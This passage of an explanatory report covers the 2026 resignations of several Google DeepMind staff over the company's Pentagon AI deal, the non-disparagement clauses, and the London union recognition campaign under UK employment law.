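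Turner left on 9 June and published his long essay on 15 July. Mayrhofer had sent his note to colleagues three weeks before Turner left, and the press reported it about a day later. Turner could have read it before he left, but he doesn't mention Mayrhofer in his article for Transformer. He writes there that once Google signed, "I just couldn't do any more work," and the reasons he gives for leaving all date from April or earlier.

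Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reports that by early August several employees had said publicly that they resigned over the deal. It also reports that several top researchers, including a co-lead of Gemini, had left for competing AI labs. Biddle notes that researchers elsewhere in the industry were quitting because they feared that AI might one day turn against humanity. Counting everyone who left DeepMind in 2026 would therefore greatly overstate the protest against the Pentagon deal.

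### The resignations in October and the BBC's report

Kirsch, who had expressed shame at the decision in April, resigned early in October. He told the BBC that Google's governance and oversight were not meaningful or sufficient for using AI safely and responsibly in military and classified settings, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

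Liguori's last day was 20 October. In a farewell letter she urged colleagues to "stay human" and wrote that she no longer believed their technology would have "a net positive impact on society". She could imagine a "fantasy world" in which AI helped to cut waste and protect ecosystems, but she thought racing to deploy AI agents in the real world was a terrible idea. That objection went beyond the terms of the Pentagon contract.

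The BBC published its report at about the time she left. According to EconoTimes, the BBC said that other DeepMind staff had left or were preparing to leave, but gave no total. In *Google deepens its ties with the military*, a Hebrew article for the Israeli news site ynet, Wolman (2026) reports that the BBC also found many employees were afraid to voice their worries because their contracts forbid them to criticise Google in public. Wolman adds that current and former staff doubted Google could check whether a human was really supervising the AI at critical moments, and thought current models were not safe enough for military use.

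Google told the BBC that it reviews public-sector contracts against its acceptable-use policies and AI principles, and that employees have channels for raising concerns. The statement about contract reviews largely misses Kirsch's point, because reviewing a contract is different from overseeing what the customer does under it.

Turner's proposal, which included detailed contract terms, reached the head of DeepMind, but he never received a decision. Liguori asked for a conversation about Nimbus but could not get it onto the agenda of a team meeting. Neither was trying to bypass management. Both are critics describing their own disputes with Google, and other employees may have fared better.

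### The lifetime ban on criticising Google

Liguori had signed a non-disparagement clause, a lifelong promise not to criticise Google. She told Breese she had always been prepared for Google to fire her, but the risk of "being sued by Google is different". She spoke out anyway, and on 21 October Kirsch congratulated her on X on her "courage to resign and speak out", in a post reproduced in Ette Media's *'Public still unaware of Google's complicity'* (2026). He also pointed out that the clause was frightening other staff.

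Colleagues then checked their own contracts and reportedly found similar terms. Dozens discussed the consequences in a dedicated group, and some compared the clause to George Orwell's *1984*, according to InternetUA's *Google employees forbidden to talk about AI* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Washington Post report. One employee argued that the public has a right to know about such a fast-changing technology, and that speaking out is often the only way people learn of its harms.

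It is uncertain whether Google could enforce the clause in Britain. Under the Employment Rights Act 1996, a contract cannot stop a worker from reporting certain kinds of wrongdoing, such as a crime or a danger to health and safety. But the act sets strict conditions for reporting them to the press, and a statement that a lawful contract is immoral probably wouldn't be protected.

In early November a Google executive told UK staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticise it after leaving. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) reported that Google had also changed the contracts of new employees, and that researchers wanted it to change the old ones too. Breese gives Liguori some of the credit, which is plausible because the assurance came only two weeks after she went public. But the assurance does not cover someone on an old contract who wants to criticise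 the Pentagon deal and keep working at DeepMind.

The clause did not stop every serving employee from speaking out. Kirsch posted his criticism in April and stayed at Google until October. Mayrhofer confirmed to the press in June, during his notice period, that the note was his, although his employment terms in Austria may have been different. None of the reports about either man mentions Google taking action against him.

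### Did anyone else fear becoming a target?

Mayrhofer is the only one of the four known to have said that the US government would likely use Google's AI against him. The others gave reasons that overlap with the rest of his note:

| | Harm to others | Israel's use of Google technology | Weak oversight | Being a target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayrhofer | will not work for armies that wage offensive war | not given as a reason | complains that top managers decide without debate | yes |
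| Kirsch | no details reported | not reported | main reason | not reported |
| Liguori | main reason | the start of her protest | says Google gives up "any monitoring power" | no |
| Turner | autonomous weapons and mass surveillance | not given as a reason | wanted binding terms and independent checks | no |

Mayrhofer's warning also applies to Liguori, because she is an EU citizen living outside the United States. But she speaks about other people, above all Palestinians and those whom armies might kill with Google's help. She comes closest to his fear when she says that accepting Google's conduct meant "legitimizing what has been tested in Gaza to become the standard". She evidently expected the same methods to spread elsewhere, but she didn't say she expected anyone to use them on her.

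Like Mayrhofer, Turner distrusted the US government, but his campaign began with its conduct inside the United States. After Department of Homeland Security officers killed at least two people in January 2026, Turner wanted Google to stop selling cloud services to the parts of the department involved. His concern widened to the Pentagon only afterwards. He later drafted contract terms that would have protected foreigners as well as Americans. Of the three, he therefore did the most about the danger that worried Mayrhofer, though he never described himself as at risk from it.

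No one appears to have said that Mayrhofer's example influenced them. Liguori and Turner had both begun their protests before he wrote the note. Kirsch resigned well after it became public, so it could have encouraged him, but he gave Google's oversight as his reason. The unnamed staff in the BBC's report may have had other motives, including Mayrhofer's.

The four would also have needed different things from Google to stay. Better governance might in principle have satisfied Kirsch, and Turner detailed the kind of contract he could have accepted. Closer supervision would not have been enough for Liguori, who argues that the greatest danger comes when AI works exactly as its makers intended. She also told Ette Media that Google had previously ignored warnings from staff and an outside consultancy that Nimbus could contribute to human rights violations, as well as a recommendation to leave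 AI tools out of the contract. Mayrhofer might have accepted a deal restricted to strictly defensive work.

### Resign, withdraw, protest or stay

Engineers who resign give up their salary and their say in the company's decisions. Turner was unemployed when he wrote his article and had not joined another AI company, but he says resigning was "not a hard decision" because he could no longer work after the signing. Mayrhofer told Business Insider that his decision was hard only because he could still do some good in Android security. He had tenure and did not depend on the pay. Many DeepMind researchers lack both advantages, and those from abroad may also need the job to keep their British work visas.

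Someone who wants to avoid that loss can try to withdraw only from work the Pentagon might use. Mayrhofer did this during his notice period, which was simple because he worked on Android. It would be nearly impossible for a researcher who trains Gemini, since that is the product Google supplies to the Pentagon. For Liguori, a partial withdrawal would have changed nothing, because her electricity project had no military purpose. She objected that such projects made the company look good, and called her own work "building the nice face of the devil". So she stopped working altogether, but could do so only while her leave lasted.

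A single researcher who stops working on Gemini is also easy to replace. Fortune (2026) reported that organisers of the London union campaign have therefore raised the idea of "research strikes", in which staff would jointly refuse to work on core products.

Employees who protest from inside keep their salary and their access. Turner believes his campaign may have made the Pentagon more hesitant about the deal, and he could hardly have put a proposal in front of Hassabis as an outsider. Liguori also still sees value in fighting from within, but told Breese that the mental toll became too great. Employees who protest can also be fired. In 2024 Google dismissed 28 who had protested against Nimbus. *GBye From Zora*, an undated farewell letter, describes how Zora organised colleagues on and off from Project Maven onwards and was fired after eight and a half years at Google. Zora had savings and,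 like Mayrhofer, could afford to go without a Google salary for a while.

Employees who stay at Google give up the least money, and many hope to influence later decisions. Turner bluntly asks, "What steering?" He argues that employees with ethical concerns won no binding provision in the Pentagon deal, and asks when their influence would count if it didn't count then. He most strongly criticizes senior colleagues such as Hassabis and Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, who pledged in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons. In his view, they can give an honest explanation of how staying fits the pledge, explain why they no longer hold to it, or quit.

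This argument is strong for people as powerful as Dean, whose departure Turner thinks would have been a disaster for Google. It is weaker for an ordinary engineer who made no such pledge and whose resignation would barely affect the company. Turner concedes that Hassabis may have prevented something worse. Staff with moral concerns may also have influenced Google's decision in February to leave the Pentagon's drone contest after an ethics review.

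Liguori goes further than Turner and says that "basically no good can be done there". Mayrhofer's work at Google is a fair counterexample. His team made encryption the default even on the cheapest Android phones, which makes seized phones harder for anyone, including a US border officer, to read. Google's sales to the Pentagon don't take that protection away from the phones' owners.

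## Why are DeepMind's London staff seeking a union, and what could it change?

Staff at Google DeepMind's London headquarters want a union mainly to gain a say in who uses their technology, which letters and individual protests have not given them. In May 2026 the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite, one of Britain's largest unions, asked Google to recognise them, which would oblige it to bargain with them. Google declined. The unions then applied to a public tribunal, and about 1,200 employees will probably vote on recognition in the coming months. If the unions win, Google will have to negotiate over pay, hours and holidays, but probably not over the Pentagon deal.

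### From the 2024 letter to the union request

In May 2024, about 200 DeepMind employees, roughly 5% of the staff, signed an internal letter against military contracts. Time magazine reported on the letter that August and linked it to Project Nimbus, Google's cloud contract with Israel. The signatories wanted managers to investigate military use of DeepMind's technology, cut off military customers and create a body to prevent such use in future. They told Time they had received no meaningful response.

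Google dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance in February 2025. By that April, about 300 London employees had sought to join the CWU, the Financial Times reported, so the union drive is at least a year older than the Pentagon deal. In May 2026, CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* still traced the drive to the abandoned pledge.

The CWU and Unite were also campaigning across all of Google UK over more ordinary grievances. Unite's *Campaign for union recognition at Google launched* lists the mass layoffs of 2023, repeated reorganisations, and concerns about pay, performance reviews and disciplinary procedures. The two unions had taken a claim against Google UK to the tribunal by November 2025, according to the Central Arbitration Committee's *CAC Outcome* (2025). In May 2026, a spokesperson said that neither Google UK nor DeepMind had a recognised union still.

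CWU members at DeepMind then voted on whether to seek recognition there. Most accounts date the vote to April 2026, but the CWU said in a statement on 20 May that it took place "earlier this month". Either date is close to 27 April, when Google signed its deal with the Pentagon, and the vote could have begun before the signing.

On 5 May the unions sent Google their request and gave it ten working days to reply. Nolan (2026) reports in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* that if the unions succeed, they will create the first union at a frontier AI lab, one of the companies that build the most advanced models. Google replied on 19 May, the last day allowed if the letter had arrived on 5 May. Mayrhofer's farewell note is dated 18 May, so he had no part in starting the campaign.

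Google declined to recognise the unions but offered to meet them through Acas, a public body that mediates in workplace disputes. A spokesperson called this "a standard next step" (Alliance News, *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*, 2026). The CWU welcomed the offer, but it had little choice because, under the tribunal's guidance, *Statutory Recognition*, a union can lose its right to apply for recognition if it rejects an employer's timely proposal to involve Acas.

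The talks did not settle the matter, and on 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the tribunal that decides contested claims for recognition. They could probably have applied much earlier, since the standard negotiating period would have ended in mid-June. They may have agreed to keep talking, or waited for rules improving unions' access to staff, which took effect on 30 October.

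### What does the 98 per cent measure?

Many reports said that DeepMind workers had voted to unionise, with 98 per cent in favour. That figure is the share of votes cast by CWU members at DeepMind, as Nolan and Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* both explain, although their headlines suggest a wider vote. People who have already joined a union are very likely to want their employer to recognise it, so the result shows that the members were united but is little evidence of what colleagues who had not joined wanted.

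Google's spokesperson told Nolan that "there has been no vote to unionize". The spokesperson meant a vote of all the staff concerned, which had not taken place, so the statement doesn't contradict the unions' figure.

Neither the CWU nor Google has published the number of votes. The best indication is that "several hundred workers" voted to unionise, according to AInauten's *Google DeepMind in talks with UK unions amid staff concern*, a summary of a Guardian report. If 300 people voted, for example, 98 per cent would be 294, or about a quarter of a workforce of 1,200. That would be a large membership for a technology company, but far from a majority of the office.

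Estimates of how many people the unions want to represent also vary. In May, Nolan reported around 1,000, Computer Weekly at least 1,000, and the CWU over 1,000. Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, reported 1,200 on 1 December. These figures are compatible, since the earlier ones were round numbers and two were minimums. The office may also have grown. The later figure may be more exact, because an employer must give the tribunal a list of everyone in the proposed group within five working days of learning of an application. The tribunal then tells the union how many names are on it. Google's list would have been due in late November, shortly before Steinhorn's article appeared.

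### What the staff want

The unions made four demands in May, according to Alliance News' *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* (2026):

- an end to the use of Google's AI by Israel and the US military
- the return of the pledge not to make AI weapons or surveillance tools
- an independent body to oversee ethics
- an individual right to refuse to work on a project on moral grounds

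The first demand is by far the most ambitious, because Google would have to give up existing customers. It is missing from the CWU's statement of 20 May, in which the union complains about the lost pledge and asks for the ethics body and the right of refusal. The union may have left it out because the press release was short, and Alliance News still listed it that day. By December, organisers speaking to Steinhorn were stressing the right of refusal, which they wanted to cover technology that lets governments kill civilians indiscriminately or conduct surveillance.

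An individual right to refuse is easier for Google to grant and would help staff assigned to a separate military project. It would be of little use to most of the people who build Gemini, because they have no such project to refuse.

The old pledge matters more for Mayrhofer's concern about Europeans, because its limits on surveillance did not depend on the target's nationality. Oddly, when the CWU, a British union representing an office in London, explained the danger of the Pentagon deal in May, it adopted the terms of the American debate and spoke of "mass surveillance of Americans".

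Some of the organisers' motives are closer to Mayrhofer's. Steinhorn, who is sympathetic to the campaign, says much of the drive came from anger at the Israeli military's use of Google's technology in Gaza. But one member told Steinhorn they had joined because AI was helping authoritarian governments in general, and they counted the US government among them. Neither this member nor the other organiser Steinhorn quotes says they expect to become a target.

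### How a union wins recognition in Britain

An employer can recognise a union voluntarily. If it refuses, the union can ask the Central Arbitration Committee to impose recognition. Parliament made this easier in the Employment Rights Act 2025, which took effect in stages. The 12 November application came late enough to fall under the newest rules, which *Statutory Recognition* describes roughly as follows.

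1. The union writes to the employer and names the "bargaining unit", the group of workers it wants to represent. The employer has ten working days to reply. If it refuses but is willing to negotiate, the two sides have another 20 working days.
2. If they fail to agree, the union applies to the committee. A panel of three has ten working days to decide whether to accept the application. The employer must have at least 21 workers, and at least 10 per cent of the bargaining unit must belong to the union. For 1,200 people, that means 120 members. The panel must reject the application if another union already has a bargaining agreement covering even one of them, with a few exceptions.
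3. The two sides have 20 working days to agree on the bargaining unit. Otherwise the panel decides, and its first concern must be whether the unit is "compatible with effective management". Google could argue, for instance, that DeepMind's London staff work too closely with other Google teams to form a unit of their own. If the panel chose a larger group, the unions would have to pass the 10 per cent test again.
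4. During the process the union can ask to meet the workers. It can also pay an independent person to send them its material, so that it reaches people at home without the union learning their addresses. Neither side may threaten workers or pay them to vote a certain way.
5. If more than half of the bargaining unit are union members, the panel can declare the union recognised without a ballot. Otherwise the workers vote in secret.
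6. If the union wins, it and the employer try to agree on how they will bargain. If they can't, the committee sets a procedure, which is legally binding unless both sides choose otherwise.

The most important change is that, since 6 April 2026, a union has needed only a majority of votes cast to win a ballot, according to *New changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025*. Previously, it also needed the support of at least 40 per cent of the bargaining unit, which for the DeepMind campaign would have meant at least 480 votes in favour from a unit of 1,200. Now, if 601 people vote, 301 are enough. Organisers told Steinhorn they hope more than half the office will vote, but the law sets no minimum turnout.

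The same reform ended the requirement for unions to show that most workers in the unit were likely to support them. Unite's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK* asked employees to sign because of that requirement, but an application no longer needs such a petition. The "several hundred" CWU voters would be enough to pass the 10 per cent test, and could win a ballot on their own if most of their opponents did not vote.

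They can't count on that. The CWU recently lost a ballot at an Apple shop in Cambridge, where all 88 eligible workers voted and only 17 supported recognition, according to the Central Arbitration Committee's *Recognition Decision* (2026). The panel had accepted the union's application in June 2025, when a union still had to show that most workers were likely to support recognition. Early signs of support can therefore be misleading, though shop workers and AI researchers may have little in common. The CWU accused Apple of unfair practices during the ballot, but the panel rejected its complaints.

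The Apple case also shows how long the process can take. The CWU applied in May 2025, the ballot closed the following March, and the final decision came on 1 June 2026. Steinhorn wrote on 1 December that DeepMind's staff would vote "soon". But if the working days are counted from 12 November, a dispute over the bargaining unit alone could last until mid-January 2027, even if the panel grants no extensions, which would make a vote before February unlikely. The vote could come earlier if Google accepts the unit the unions propose.

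If the unions lost, they could not apply again for substantially the same group until three years after the committee accepted their application. Withdrawing after acceptance to avoid a defeat would not lift this restriction.

Meanwhile, *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Google gave a different union, Prospect, access to its UK staff in November. Prospect, which represents many engineers and scientists, can meet employees at Google's offices and explain the benefits of membership, but the agreement gives it no right to bargain for them. Google said it had signed to comply with the new law while preserving "direct dialogue" with its staff. An access agreement does not block the DeepMind application.

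### Pay, hours and holidays

The campaign's main weakness is the narrow scope of the law it relies on. When the committee imposes recognition, the employer must negotiate over pay, hours and holidays, but it doesn't have to agree to what the union asks for. If the committee also has to set the bargaining procedure, the employer must consult the union about training. The law doesn't require the employer to bargain over its choice of customers, ethics reviews or a right to refuse work.

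Google has stressed this limit. In May its spokesperson said it had declined a request "to bargain collectively on pay, hours and holiday", but didn't mention the demands about military work. Steinhorn reports that management now argues staff cannot use a union to negotiate over contracts and technologies. That accurately describes what the committee can impose, but the law doesn't prevent Google from agreeing to discuss more.

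UK law defines collective bargaining much more broadly than the three compulsory subjects, to include the allocation of work, employees' duties and disciplinary matters. A right to refuse military projects could fit this definition because it concerns what managers may tell employees to do and what happens to employees who refuse. Cancelling the Pentagon deal fits much less well. Google could accept either demand, but a ballot could not force it to.

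The unions expected the objection that recognition for pay, hours and holidays is "too limiting", which Unite includes in its list of common questions from Google staff. Unite's petition asks for bargaining on those three subjects, but organisers also want to put the right of refusal into a collective agreement. Their argument rests mainly on bargaining power. DeepMind's researchers are hard to replace, and the company worries so much about losing them that it has had no layoffs in years, according to Steinhorn. A union with a legal right to meet management about pay could raise military work at the same meetings, and managers anxious to keep their staff might listen.

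One researcher gave Nolan a more modest version of this argument, saying that employees' leverage had never been "very direct" and had worked by making controversial projects more trouble than they were worth. The researcher hoped a union could win staff a seat in ethics reviews, in decisions about releasing AI, or even on the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company. These would all be voluntary concessions by Google.

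There is some evidence that pressure works. After Liguori went public about her non-disparagement clause, the company began considering changes to existing contracts, Steinhorn reports. Employees also think the bad publicity has made managers more cautious towards the union. But changing a contract clause is a small concession for Google, so success there is weak evidence that staff could get it to withdraw from the Pentagon deal. Withdrawing would mean losing a customer and might expose Google to the kind of retaliation Anthropic suffered.

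Because classified work is secret, a seat in an ethics review would be most useful before Google signs its next contract, when union representatives could still object to the terms.

### Have there been any research strikes?

The CWU said in May that its campaign would include in-person protests and "research strikes", in which staff would jointly refuse to work on products such as Gemini. No research strike has been reported. On 1 December Liguori, who took part in the union drive before she resigned, told Steinhorn, "I'm not saying we are close to a strike."

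She still thinks the threat is powerful, because models such as Gemini need continuous work and companies "cannot afford strikes". That is probably true of a long strike by many people with rare skills. It is less clear that a short strike would hurt, since a model that is already running can keep answering requests while its researchers are away, and the Pentagon would probably not notice for some time.

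Organisers can strike without first winning recognition, but they need a lawful dispute. In Britain, an employer can normally sue a union that calls a strike unless the union has held a proper postal ballot and the dispute is mainly about matters such as pay, duties or the allocation of work. A research strike for the right to refuse military projects would probably meet that test. A strike only to end the Pentagon deal would be riskier, because a court might call it political. That makes the right of refusal the more practical demand here too, even though it would restrain the Pentagon less.

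The staff's position may also weaken over time. DeepMind employees told Steinhorn that they want to unionise before companies can claim that AI can replace the researchers too.

### Google's offices in Zurich, Munich and elsewhere

Staff at Google's offices in Zurich, Munich and elsewhere on the European mainland do not appear to have run a comparable union campaign against the Pentagon deal. Zurich staff have organised before, but their 2023 walkout was over job cuts. Employees in these offices may have signed the April letter to Pichai, which was not tied to any one office.

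The organised response by Google's European staff has come almost entirely from London, which is outside the EU. Some of those involved, including Liguori, are EU citizens, and the unions' Google UK petition was open to UK employees of any nationality. But union recognition in the UK could not cover anyone employed in Munich or Zurich.

Employees in the EU would have to rely on their own countries' laws, which may not give them more power. In Germany, for example, staff can elect a works council with a strong say over working hours and technology that monitors employees, but the council can't veto the company's choice of customers.

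Steinhorn asked the London organisers whether staff in other countries or at other AI companies wanted to copy their campaign. One replied that people in the United States worry more about AI threatening humanity's survival than about military contracts, though that worry might lead them to form unions too. The organiser added that some employees at Anthropic were interested in organising, partly because they feared its corporate structure would concentrate power, but gave no example from the EU.
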